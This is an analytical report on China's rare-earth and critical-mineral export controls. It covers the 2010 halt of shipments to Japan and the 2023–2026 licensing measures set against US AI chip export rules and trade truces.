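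A bill of materials also doesn't distinguish a magnet that lasts 20 years from a chamber lining that needs replacing within months, or show how much material manufacturers, traders or governments have in stock. It treats the recipe as fixed, but if the price of gallium rose tenfold, some buyers would switch to silicon carbide and others would recycle more scrap. An engineer can list those options and their drawbacks, but measuring how quickly buyers adopt them requires data on prices and purchases.

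## The 2010 rare-earth dispute

The 2010 dispute provides the longest record of how buyers react when China restricts one of the four materials. China then produced about 97 percent of the world's rare earths. Its government cut export quotas in July, and in September shipments to Japan stalled in Chinese ports during a territorial dispute over islands. Prices rose at least tenfold, then fell back. Commentators disagree about whether the episode proves that rare earths are an effective weapon.

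### Quotas before the collision

The restrictions began as industrial policy. In 1985 China started refunding exporters' value-added tax to encourage rare-earth sales abroad. As its own factories came to need more of the metals, it ended the refunds in 2005, added export duties in 2007 and lowered the export quota year after year.

The July 2010 cut was much larger than the earlier ones. It capped shipments for the rest of the year at about 8,000 tonnes, down 72 percent from nearly 28,500 tonnes in the same months of 2009, according to the Carnegie Council, a US ethics institute. The quota for the whole year fell by 40 percent, from 50,145 to 30,258 tonnes. Accounts of the dispute use both percentages, often without explaining that they cover different periods.

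China said it was fighting illegal mining and pollution. Vekasi (2018), in *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*, thinks this was probably not the main motive and finds more evidence for economic nationalism. An export quota keeps raw material cheap at home and expensive abroad, which gives foreign manufacturers a reason to move to China, and some Japanese producers began to move.

### The collision and the halt

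On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku islands, which Japan administers and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan arrested the captain and extended his detention on 19 September. China suspended ministerial contacts, discouraged tourism to Japan and detained four Japanese nationals.

From 21 September, Japanese traders reported that rare-earth cargoes had stopped leaving Chinese ports. *Traders* (Yuasa, 2010) cited trading-company officials who had heard that only shipments to Japan had stopped. Companies were thought to hold several months of stock. Japan released the captain on 25 September. Some cargoes moved a few days later, but delays continued until late November. Industry officials said China had also held up some shipments to the United States and Europe.

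Banri Kaieda, Japan's minister for economic and fiscal policy, called the halt a "de-facto export prohibition" on 28 September. Two weeks later Japan's trade minister, Akihiro Ohata, said the situation had "not at all returned to normal" (Yamaguchi, 2010, *Japanese minister says China rare earth de facto export ban persists*). But Chinese Premier Wen Jiabao said on 8 October that China "has not and will not obstruct the trade of rare earths". His commerce minister, Chen Deming, had suggested in a television interview that Chinese businesses might be pausing shipments out of patriotism.

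### Was there an embargo?

Shipments to Japan were disrupted. Japan's trade ministry surveyed 152 firms that autumn and received 66 replies, and all 31 respondents that traded rare earths reported difficulties. According to Vekasi, 45 percent reported cargoes stopped in the customs area, 35 percent reported licences refused at customs and 25 percent reported new paperwork they could not complete. Japanese firms had an incentive to exaggerate, however, so the customs figures are a useful check.

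International Business Times' *Japan rare earths imports from China jump in Dec* gives the Japanese finance ministry's monthly import data and a 2010 total of 23,310 tonnes from China. Subtracting imports for September to December from that total leaves an average of 1,884 tonnes a month for January to August.

| Month in 2010 | Imports from China (tonnes) | Against the January–August average |
|---|---|---|
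| September | 2,246 | 19% above |
| October | 1,278 | 32% below |
| November | 634 | 66% below |
| December | 4,080 | 117% above |

In October and November combined, Japan received about 1,860 tonnes less than usual, or roughly one month's supply. December's imports were about 2,200 tonnes above average, which more than made up for the shortfall. For the whole year, Japan imported 49 percent more from China than in 2009, a recession year.

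Sceptics doubt that China imposed a targeted ban. East Asia Forum's *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* (2013), by King and Armstrong, questioned whether the ban happened, though others were already citing it as a standard example of Chinese economic coercion. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued the same year that imports at Japanese ports did not follow the pattern an export ban would produce. Other sceptics attribute the shortage to the July quota, which had angered Japan well before the collision.

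The quota does not explain the timing well. *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, an essay by Wang, Cook and Teixeira of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, cites observers at the time who expected exporters to have quota left until late October at the earliest. Traders also said that producers with plenty of quota had "been dissuaded" from exporting. The December surge is further evidence, because if exporters had run out of quota in the autumn, they could not legally have shipped so much before the next year's allowance opened.

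Japan recorded 8,238 tonnes of imports from China in the last four months of 2010, more than the roughly 8,000 tonnes that China allowed for all countries in the second half of the year. Some of that material may have left under the first-half quota, and some may have been smuggled or classified differently by the two countries. SMM's *Japan Rare Earths Imports from China Plunge in Nov* (2010) cites analysts who partly attributed the trickle of imports during the halt to differences in classification.

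Wang and colleagues also argue that monthly totals are too coarse to rule out a ban, because they combine cheap cerium with scarce dysprosium and because urgent purchases from other countries could hide a fall in Chinese supplies. The first point is sound, but the second does not fit these months. SMM's figures imply that Japan's imports from other countries fell too, from about 1,400 tonnes in September to about 540 in November. Monthly volumes also vary widely in normal times, so two low months would prove little without the companies' testimony.

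It is harder to establish who ordered the halt. A Chinese manufacturing executive told the newspaper *Asahi* that customs officials had given instructions to stop exports until 29 September. In late 2012, the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* more or less conceded that China had halted shipments to Japan without publicly admitting to sanctions. According to domain-b's *China-Japan territorial stand off hits rare earths imports into Japan* (2010), Ohata quoted a Chinese official who acknowledged stepped-up inspections of all rare-earth shipments, not only those to Japan. There is strong evidence that an undeclared stoppage began in response to the collision and fell mainly on Japan. Nobody has published an order from Beijing, so it remains possible that customs officials or lower authorities went further than the leadership intended.

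Vekasi tried to separate the effect of the alleged embargo from that of quotas and prices. The study measured how evenly Japan and the United States spread their rare-earth imports among supplier countries each month from 2005 to 2014, on a scale from 0 (one supplier) to 1 (many). It then used a vector error correction model, a statistical method for variables that move together over the long run, to estimate the effects of relative Chinese prices, the room left under the quota, and a variable that switched from 0 to 1 when the embargo began. For Japan, the embargo variable had a coefficient of 0.144 (standard error 0.031), a clear rise in diversification. For the United States, which faced the same quotas and prices but no political threat, the coefficient was 0.013, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

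The comparison is good evidence that Japanese buyers responded to the political shock, but weaker evidence about what Chinese officials did, since a false report of an embargo could have frightened buyers just as much. The variable also stays at 1 for every later month, so it picks up anything else that changed in Japan but not in the United States, including the March 2011 earthquake. The import data record the country that shipped the material, so Chinese metal sold through Vietnam counts as diversification.

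It is also uncertain whether the halt achieved anything politically. Japan freed the captain four days after the shipments stopped. Its factories had months of stock, so a shortage cannot have forced the decision, though fear of one may have contributed. The halt was one of several pressures on Japan, and it lasted two months after the captain went home. China gained nothing in the larger dispute over the islands, which Japan's government effectively nationalised in 2012.

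### The price spike and the trade case

Most of the price rise came after shipments to Japan had resumed, so the two-month halt cannot have caused most of it. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, found that unit prices rose by factors ranging from 10 for terbium and europium to 45 for cerium. Prices peaked in mid to late 2011. China's further measures probably contributed more than the halt. It raised export duties on some products in January 2011 and had introduced new quotas on alloys of iron and rare earths by May. Gholz and Hughes (2021) found that some firms outside China held stocks but would not sell them for fear of running out.

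It may seem odd that cerium, one of the most plentiful rare earths, rose the most. A quota measured by weight helps to explain this. If p is the price inside China and q the market value of permission to export one kilogram, the price abroad is

p(abroad) = p(China) + q

If q is $50, an element that costs $5 in China sells for $55 abroad, 11 times as much, while one that costs $500 sells for only 10 percent more. Exporters with limited tonnage also prefer to ship the more valuable elements. Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think* puts cerium at $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 and $150.55 in July 2011, which roughly fits this pattern. The tenfold rise in terbium's price must have had other causes, such as hoarding and real scarcity.

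The United States, joined by Japan, the European Union and Canada, began a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 13 March 2012 over China's published restrictions, not the halt. Physics Today's *Trade officials consider how to react to China’s rare-earth policy* (2010) had noted that Japan had little to take to the WTO because China had neither acknowledged nor documented the halt. China defended its quotas as conservation of an exhaustible natural resource. The WTO panel rejected that defence, concluded that the quotas served industrial policy, and ruled against China in 2014. China dropped the quotas in 2015.

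By then prices had been falling for more than three years. The ruling may have prevented another squeeze by quota, but it came too late to help buyers in 2011. Beattie (2015), in *Rare earths and China’s self-correcting folly*, credits the market as much as the trade rules and adds that Chinese companies undermined the quotas with the same tricks they used to evade other governments' trade barriers. China also kept the means to control exports, replacing the quota with an export licence and the export tax with a resource tax based on value.

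### What Japan did

On 1 October 2010, ten days after the halt began, Japan's trade ministry invited companies to apply for subsidies to reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths. It offered about 42 billion yen ($513 million) and aimed to cut that reliance by a third. Of the 160 projects that qualified, 65 sought to use less rare earth or find substitutes, 62 involved recycling, and only seven were for new sources of supply.

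Japan's rare-earth consumption fell. Seaman (2012), in *Rare Earths and the East China Sea*, calculated that Japan imported 6,100 tonnes in the first half of 2012, an annual pace of about 12,200 tonnes. That was 57 percent below 2010 and about a third below the recession year of 2009. Magnet makers were meeting up to 30 percent of their raw material needs by recycling their own production waste, and some glassmakers had replaced cerium polishing powder with zirconium and other materials. A weak economy and the 2011 earthquake also cut demand, and Seaman does not estimate how much each cause contributed.

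New mines came later. Japan invested $250 million in the Australian company Lynas in 2011, according to CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*. Lynas began producing light rare-earth oxides at its Malaysian plant in 2013, after prices had fallen far below their peak. Japanese firms also looked for supplies in Kazakhstan, Vietnam and India. The trading house Sumitomo had formed a venture with Kazakhstan's state nuclear company in June 2010, before the collision, so the dispute accelerated a search that the quotas had already started.

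China's direct share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from 82 percent in 2010 to 49 percent in the first half of 2012. Lynas had not yet produced anything, so its plant cannot have caused that early drop. Part of the drop was Chinese material shipped through other countries. Laos, which had no operating rare-earth mine, began to appear in the statistics as a supplier, and imports from Vietnam rose from 334 tonnes in 2009 to 1,282 in 2011, before Vietnam's own production was significant. The business-school journal Knowledge at Wharton reported that most of the rare earths sold to Japan in 2012 still originated in China.

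Japan's later diversification was more genuine but limited. Vekasi puts China's share at around 60 percent by weight in early 2018, when much of the rest came from Lynas through Malaysia. CSIS gives 63 percent for rare-earth metals alone in 2024, and RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, gives 60 to 70 percent for rare earths as a whole. Japan has cut its direct dependence by roughly a quarter from the 2010 figure, but it still buys almost all its heavy rare earths from China. In May 2026, *China cuts Japan off from some materials amid diplomatic spat* (Reuters, 2026) reported that China had not sent Japan several heavy rare earths for at least four months.

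### Did the weapon fail?

Those who think the halt failed point to how quickly buyers adjusted. Vekasi concludes that Japan's response defeated the purpose of the halt and brought Japan closer to China's neighbours. Gholz and Hughes also treat the episode as a case of market adjustment. Alfaro and colleagues attribute the fall in prices to China relaxing its restrictions and to lower demand, as inventors found ways to use less rare earth. They think new foreign producers played a smaller part. The halt also hurt China. Seaman reports that Chinese factories complained when Japanese components containing rare earths failed to arrive, and he thinks this helped to end the halt.

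Other analysts emphasize how little changed after prices fell. Zhang (2025) writes that Western dependence on Chinese rare earths "has barely budged" since 2010. The American company Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California but went bankrupt in 2015. The mine restarted under new owners, including a Chinese minority shareholder, and for years sent its output to China for processing. Lynas survived with Japanese support, but few other ventures produced much. CSIS calls the claim that Japan successfully reduced its risk "misguided".

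Both accounts are right, but about largely different periods. Between 2011 and 2015 buyers adapted, so China could not keep prices high. The fall in prices, however, removed the reason to invest in rival producers, and private investors could not count on another price spike to save their investments. A government that can raise and lower the price of a material can therefore lose a dispute and still keep its chokepoint.

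Yang, who studies Sino-Japanese relations at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, argues that Japan's diversification and the collapse in prices led Beijing to tighten its hold on the industry. In 2010 the industry had more than 2,000 mines, which made it hard to police. The government grouped producers into six state-owned conglomerates and in 2021 merged those into two. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025), the WTO ruling also led China to focus more on regulating the industry at home. A 2020 law gave the government broad authority to control exports on national-security grounds.

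### How far the lesson carries to AI hardware

China's 2010 quotas limited total export tonnage. AI hardware makers would do well under such a rule because they can outbid most other buyers. Since 2023 China has relied on licences, which officials can refuse based on who will use the material and for what. Licensing can exclude a chip-equipment maker no matter how much it offers to pay. It can also spare buyers China does not want to provoke, which would weaken the kind of shared grievance that led several governments to complain to the WTO.

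Smuggling weakened the 2010 controls. Industry experts estimated that illegal mines supplied almost half of China's rare-earth exports before 2010, and in 2011 the government reported seizing 769 tonnes of smuggled products. Enforcement is probably better now that two groups dominate the industry. But AI hardware needs so little of some materials that a small amount of smuggling would be enough to meet the need. One polishing step for a million wafers uses about two tonnes of ceria, a tiny fraction of the 769 tonnes seized, though smugglers would struggle to supply chipmaking grades.

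The savings of 2010 to 2012 came partly from uses in which buyers could accept a different material, such as polishing glass. A glassmaker's success in replacing cerium is weak evidence that a chip plant could replace yttria in its etching chambers, where a change of material can mean months of retesting. The rare-earth case is also hard to apply to gallium and germanium. When rare-earth prices rose, two large deposits were available for development, at Mountain Pass in California and Mount Weld in Australia. Gallium and germanium are byproducts and have no idle mines to reopen. Graphite is more like rare earths in this respect.

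The halt also lasted only two months, and factories had several months of stock, so it could not show how they behave once they run out. China now has less to fear from its own restrictions than it did in 2010, because its factories make far more of the magnets they once bought from Japan.

The events of 2010 show that a 97 percent share of production does not guarantee lasting control over buyers, and that high prices do not reliably create lasting competitors. They also show that a government can interrupt trade within days without announcing a policy. They are not enough to estimate the odds that the next embargo will fail, or how long it would last, because the quota cut, the halt, the recession's aftermath and an earthquake all came within two years, and no comparable country went through the same period without them. China's aims were also narrower than holding back a technology. It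 wanted a fishing captain released and cheap materials for its own manufacturers, and neither required keeping rare earths from a particular foreign industry for years.

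## Export controls and bargains, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the 2010 halt, China's restrictions since 2023 are published. The Ministry of Commerce issues them as numbered announcements that list the controlled items and the buyers officials should refuse. The United States publishes its limits on AI chips in a similar form. Researchers can use the dates and terms in both sets of documents to check whether China has used materials to win access to AI compute.

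| American or allied measure | Chinese materials measure that followed | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: US limits on AI chips and chipmaking tools | None for nine months | – |
| 30 June 2023: Dutch licences for lithography machines | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | 3 |
| 17 October 2023: wider US chip limits | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite | 3 |
| 2 December 2024: US limits on high-bandwidth memory | 3 December 2024: Announcement No. 46 | 1 |
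| 13 January 2025: US AI Diffusion Rule | None clearly linked | – |
| 2 April 2025: US tariffs | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | 2 |
| 29 September 2025: US affiliates rule | 9 October 2025: Announcements No. 61, No. 62 and others | 10 |
| 8 June 2026: longer US list of Chinese military companies | 22 June 2026: controls on ten US firms | 14 |
| 16 November 2026: US rule on chips sent to five countries | None by early December | – |

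### Gallium, germanium and graphite

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. China first responded with controls on materials three days after the Netherlands, the home of ASML, published its own licence requirement for some lithography machines. China announced that exporters of eight gallium products and six germanium products would need licences from 1 August 2023.

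The gallium list included the metal as well as gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, compounds used in short-range lasers and power converters. The germanium list included germanium tetrachloride, which manufacturers use to make optical fibre. Exporters had to name the final user and the purpose. The rule applied to every destination, and the ministry said it was not aimed at any country. Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, told *China Daily* the same week that the rule was only the start of China's countermeasures.

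In October 2023 BIS tightened its limits to cover chips such as the H800, which Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to fall just outside the 2022 rules. Three days later China announced export licensing for graphite, effective 1 December. The controlled items included the purified flake and spherical graphite used in battery anodes, which drew most of the press coverage. They also included synthetic graphite that is more than 99.9 percent pure, denser than 1.73 grams per cubic centimetre and above a set bending strength. Graphite for silicon crystal furnaces can meet all three tests, so the rule gave Chinese officials some power over a material that wafer makers need.

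### Announcement No. 46

On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking tool to China. It also added 140 organisations to its Entity List of foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply. China replied the next day with Announcement No. 46, its first materials control to name the United States.

The first clause bans exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to US military users or for military purposes. The second clause, as summarised in Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), in principle barred exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and required stricter checks on the users and uses of graphite.

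This was a real attempt to cut off supply, but it covered only exports to the United States. Asian factories assemble most accelerators and optical modules, and they could still apply for Chinese gallium. American buyers already got most of their gallium metal through other countries. The ministry tried to close that gap by warning that anyone in a third country who passed Chinese goods on to the United States would be legally liable, but it did not set up a system for checking until No. 61, ten months later.

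The close timing of these first three measures would be unlikely by chance. If the United States and its allies took ten notable chip measures in the 788 days between October 2022 and December 2024, the three days after each would cover about 4 percent of the period. China issued five notable materials measures in that time, including a ban on exporting rare-earth separation technology in December 2023 and licence requirements for antimony exports in August 2024. The odds of at least three of the five falling in those windows by chance are about 1 in 2,000, or about 1 in 60 if the windows are ten days long.

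Beijing almost certainly timed some announcements as replies to American measures, but those measures did not necessarily cause the Chinese ones. A list of controlled alloys takes months to draft, and officials can keep one ready for a suitable day. China did not answer the American measure of October 2022, which suggests that it had not yet prepared such a list or saw no advantage in using one.

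### Seven rare earths and the bargains of summer 2025

In February 2025, on the day a new American tariff took effect, China required export licences for five more metals, including indium in the form of indium phosphide, the laser material for longer optical links. On 4 April, two days after President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China's Announcement No. 18 required export licences for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026) describes the rule as retaliation for those tariffs.

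The list came out of a dispute over American tariffs, but it directly affects chipmaking. It includes yttrium oxide, which lines etching chambers, and magnets containing dysprosium or terbium. It leaves out cerium, so it does not cover polishing slurry made from it. The list applies to exports to every country, so Japanese makers of chamber parts and Dutch makers of lithography machines also needed Chinese permission.

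On 9 April, after China's materials measure, BIS told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to meet the 2023 limits. The two governments agreed in Geneva in May to lower tariffs, and China promised to lift the countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. American officials then accused China of approving rare-earth licences too slowly. In late May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software and some other goods to China.

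The United States imposed the software limits in response to slow rare-earth licences. After talks in London in June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Washington would lift its retaliatory restrictions once rare earths arrived, and it lifted the software limits in early July. This is the clearest exchange of minerals for part of the chip supply chain.

It is less clear whether the United States traded H20 sales for rare earths. In June Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary and chief negotiator, told Congress that there was no trade of chips for rare earths. In mid-July Nvidia said that the government would allow H20 sales after all, and Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Bessent also said that the United States had used the chip limits in the negotiations.

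Lutnick made the most direct official link on record between AI chips and critical materials, but he had a reason to make it. Members of Congress were criticising the chip sales as a gift to a rival, and presenting them as a trade for magnets made them easier to defend. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, gave a different reason for the sales, that they would keep Chinese developers from depending on Huawei's chips.

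China never confirmed that it had asked for the H20. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials then discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. These actions are hard to reconcile with the idea that China had just used magnets to obtain H20s. Beijing may have wanted to establish that Washington would negotiate over chip controls, or it may have expected better chips. The United States may also have offered the H20 even though it was not a high priority for China.

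### Announcements No. 61 and No. 62

The US affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended Entity List restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. Until then, a listed company could often keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. China responded on 9 October with export controls on five more rare earths, processing equipment, battery technology and synthetic graphite for anodes.

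Two of the announcements went further than any earlier control. Announcement No. 62 required permission to export the technology for mining, separating and smelting rare earths, and for making and recycling magnets. It also barred Chinese citizens from helping foreign projects with this work unless they had permission. By slowing the building of plants elsewhere, No. 62 could prolong a shortage that the other controls had started.

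The other measure was extraterritorial. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an English translation, China's Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). The notice would require a foreign company to get a permit from Beijing before shipping certain foreign-made goods from one foreign country to another. It has three triggers:

- The item contains listed Chinese rare earths worth 0.1 percent or more of the item's value.
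- The item comes from a foreign plant that used Chinese rare earths and technology for processing them or making magnets. Many lawyers read the Chinese original more broadly, as covering items made with Chinese technology whatever the source of the metal.
- The item itself originally came from China.

The list is narrower than the publicity implied. It covers samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets with dysprosium or terbium, parts and modules containing such magnets, and sputtering targets, the metal discs chipmakers use to deposit thin films. The listed rare earths are mostly metals and alloys. Yttrium oxide (yttria) is not listed, so the notice would not have applied to a chamber lining made in Japan from Chinese yttria, although exporting the yttria from China still required a licence under the April rules. Gallium, germanium and graphite are not listed either.

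The 0.1 percent threshold looks severe, but because it is a share of value it works differently on cheap and expensive goods. Let v be the value of the listed rare earths in an item and V the value of the whole item. The notice applies when

v ÷ V ≥ 0.001

A magnet containing dysprosium easily exceeds the threshold, because dysprosium is a large part of its cost. If an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine priced at about $200 million contained a tonne of magnets that were 5 percent dysprosium, the 50 kilograms of dysprosium would be worth $50,000 even at $1,000 a kilogram, or 0.025 percent of the machine's price. The neodymium would not count, because it is not on the list. The machine would fall well below the threshold, while the magnets and many of the modules inside it would exceed it. China's control would therefore apply when a supplier in Germany or Japan shipped magnets to ASML,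 but probably not when ASML shipped the machine to Taiwan.

The drafting leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers finished products. The list mentions only parts, components and modules, but the form that sellers must pass to their customers extends the rule to any product "that can be used independently" and exceeds the threshold. Each seller would have to tell the next buyer the Chinese rare-earth content, and an applicant would have to submit documents to the ministry, which would treat the Chinese version as definitive. Beijing would thereby learn who supplies whom in the chip industry. This knowledge is the second kind of power that Farrell and Newman described in their work on networks.

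The notice sorts applications by user and purpose. Officials would in principle refuse foreign military users, and companies on China's control lists together with subsidiaries they own by half or more. They would also in principle refuse anything for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, military use or improving "potential military capabilities". They would decide case by case on applications in these areas:

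- research on or production of logic chips at 14 nanometres or smaller;
- research on or production of memory chips with 256 or more layers;
- equipment, testing tools or materials for making those chips;
- research on AI with potential military uses.

Every leading AI accelerator uses a process well below 14 nanometres, so the first item covers them all. The memory threshold fits less well because it describes flash storage, which manufacturers build up in hundreds of layers, whereas high-bandwidth memory is a stack of perhaps 8 to 16 separate chips. Suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, which limits accelerator output, would therefore fall outside the layer threshold, though officials could still reach some of them through the clause on AI.

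The clause on "AI with potential military uses", which calls for a case-by-case decision, also overlaps with the outright refusal of exports that would improve potential military capabilities. An AI laboratory with a defence contract could fall under either rule, and the ministry would decide which applied.

Anyone familiar with American chip controls would recognise most of these devices.

| Subject | China's No. 61 | Nearest American rule |
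|---|---|---|
| Foreign-made goods, by content | Listed Chinese rare earths at 0.1% of value or more | US content above 25% of value for most destinations, with no minimum for some chip items |
| Foreign-made goods, by technology | Made with rare-earth processing or magnet technology | Foreign direct product rule: made with US technology or tools |
| Subsidiaries | Owned 50% or more by a listed firm | Affiliates rule: owned 50% or more by listed firms |
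| Logic chips | 14 nm or smaller | 16 or 14 nm or smaller |
| Flash memory | 256 layers or more | 128 layers or more |
| Advanced chip plants | Case by case | Usual refusal for Chinese-owned plants, case by case for foreign-owned plants in China |

The resemblance is strong evidence that the Chinese drafters worked from American models, and their 50 percent clause came only ten days after BIS's own. But the United States controls the chips, the design software and much of the equipment, each of which a rival needs years to reproduce. China controls traces of metal in a magnet, and a manufacturer can, given time, buy the metal elsewhere or redesign the part.

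In *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, a CSIS analysis published on the day of the announcement, Baskaran (2025) judged that the controls strengthened China's bargaining position before a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping. The dates in the notice fit that reading, since the first two triggers, which covered foreign-made goods, were to take effect only on 1 December, leaving seven weeks to bargain. Trump replied on 10 October by threatening an extra 100 percent tariff and controls on critical software.

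### The truce in Korea

Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. According to the Chinese ministry's account, quoted by the law firm Pillsbury, the two countries would each suspend measures for one year. The United States would suspend its rule on companies at least 50 percent owned by listed firms, and China would suspend the measures it had announced on 9 October. Transport Topics' *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* also reported the deal as an exchange of the rare-earth pause for an American rollback.

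Both governments carried out that part quickly. China's suspension ran from 7 November 2025 to 10 November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). BIS suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *US trade deal with China update* (2025). The parts of No. 61 that covered foreign-made goods therefore never came into force, and nobody knows whether Beijing could have enforced them.

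The two accounts differ on the older controls. In *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the White House said that China would issue general licences, which cover many shipments instead of one, for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. It called this "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". Geopolitechs' *General License for Rare Earths and Critical Minerals?* found notable differences between the statements. The pause on the October measures matched what Beijing had announced. Later in November, China also suspended the second clause of No. 46, but it did not repeal the licensing requirements of 2023 or April 2025.

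The measures each side gave up in Korea were almost all new. The affiliates rule had been in force for six weeks, and the October controls had been partly in force for about four. The main American limits on chips and the main Chinese licensing requirements stayed. China had used its position in rare earths to remove an addition to the chip controls, but not the controls themselves.

Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi had discussed chips but not Blackwell, Nvidia's best line at the time. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an older but powerful accelerator, if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. BIS rates chips by multiplying their trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and the H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's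 score of about 2,370.

Fear of another round of Chinese mineral controls may have influenced the decision to allow H200 sales to China, but so may Nvidia's lobbying and the argument about Huawei that Sacks had made in July. In his announcement, Trump cited American jobs, taxpayers and national security and did not mention rare earths. The truce was then five weeks old, and its published terms contained nothing on AI chip sales. BIS wrote the policy into its rules in January 2026, with case-by-case review and a cap on volumes. That month Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had told agents H200s could not enter, and later that Beijing had approved a first batch. China was slow to accept the chips, as it had been with the H20, although some American critics described them as a prize for China.

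### The summits of 2026

The leaders met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the first meeting, the White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that China would "address U.S. concerns" over shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium, indium and other critical minerals, and over limits on the sale of processing equipment and technology. Chip and laser makers would miss yttrium and indium first, and the inclusion of both suggests that the licences promised six months earlier had not ended the shortages.

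Beijing's own summary did not mention rare earths (S&P Global, 2026). In S&P Global's *Rare earth trade détente could undermine Western investments* (2026), industry experts called the understanding political positioning and doubted that it was a concrete commitment. The White House list contained no chip sales, and the Board of Trade that the two leaders created covers only "non-sensitive goods", which would hardly include advanced chips.

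The truce did not stop retaliation over other disputes. On 8 June the United States added companies to its list of those it considers linked to the Chinese military. Two weeks later China put ten American firms on its export control list, including MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine, and USA Rare Earth. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* calls the step largely symbolic for magnet exports but more serious for American efforts to build a separate supply chain, which could face higher costs and delays. It also describes the step as long planned, which supports the view that Beijing prepares such lists in advance.

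In September the two governments extended the truce by only two months, which Bessent said gave them more time. According to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), American officials said that China's rare-earth deliveries were falling short. By November the American requests included easing the rare-earth curbs, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described continuing disagreement over AI chips and export controls. The Shenzhen meeting produced no announced deal on either subject.

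AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes analysts who think delay suits Beijing. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said China had learned to fulfil its promises step by step. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group counted "the easing of the technology embargo" among China's gains. Wang was judging the whole year of diplomacy, and no published agreement says China received that easing in exchange for minerals.

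### How officials decide on licences

Licensing rules leave officials discretion, and the documents do not show how they use it. Under No. 46, officials are to refuse licences "in principle". No. 61 provides for case-by-case review, and the April 2025 licences depend on how the ministry judges each user. Chinese regulations allow 45 working days (about nine weeks) for a decision, but an official can delay a factory for much longer by asking for more information, without refusing the licence.

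China publishes no register of export licence applications, approvals and refusals, so outsiders cannot tell whether a general licence covers a company's whole needs or a token amount, or whether the ministry treats a magnet for a car differently from one for a lithography machine. US law also keeps most licence applications confidential, and most of what is known about the terms on which BIS approved individual H20 or H200 orders comes from companies and the press.

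China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) quotes experts who describe a shift to comprehensive, rules-based management of these exports. The rules have become more detailed, but the same texts and the same promise of general licences were in place in late 2025 and late 2026, while AsiaOne reported that rare-earth shipments remained far below their level before the trade war escalated. The shortfall must come from unpublished decisions, or from buyers and exporters who have stopped trying to trade. Separating those causes requires shipment and price records.

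Private understandings also don't appear in published documents. In November 2026 China's foreign ministry accused the United States of breaking "common understandings reached by the two sides" on trade. If those understandings included a promise to limit new chip controls, neither government has published it.

### The position in early December 2026

| Measure | Status | Next date |
|---|---|---|
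| Chinese licences for gallium, germanium and graphite (2023) | In force | None set |
| No. 46, first clause: US military users | In force | None set |
| No. 46, second clause: gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials and graphite to the US | Suspended | 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force | None set |
| Chinese measures of October 2025, including No. 61 and No. 62 | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
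| US affiliates rule | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| US rule on five countries and remote access | In force since 19 November 2026 | 17 February 2027 for existing data centres |

The suspensions of China's October 2025 measures and the BIS affiliates rule still end on the same date. On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause to 10 January in a statement that gave no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). BIS also extended its suspension to 10 January in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

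A week later the United States tightened its chip controls anyway. BIS filed a rule on 16 November that took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that the chips will go on to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

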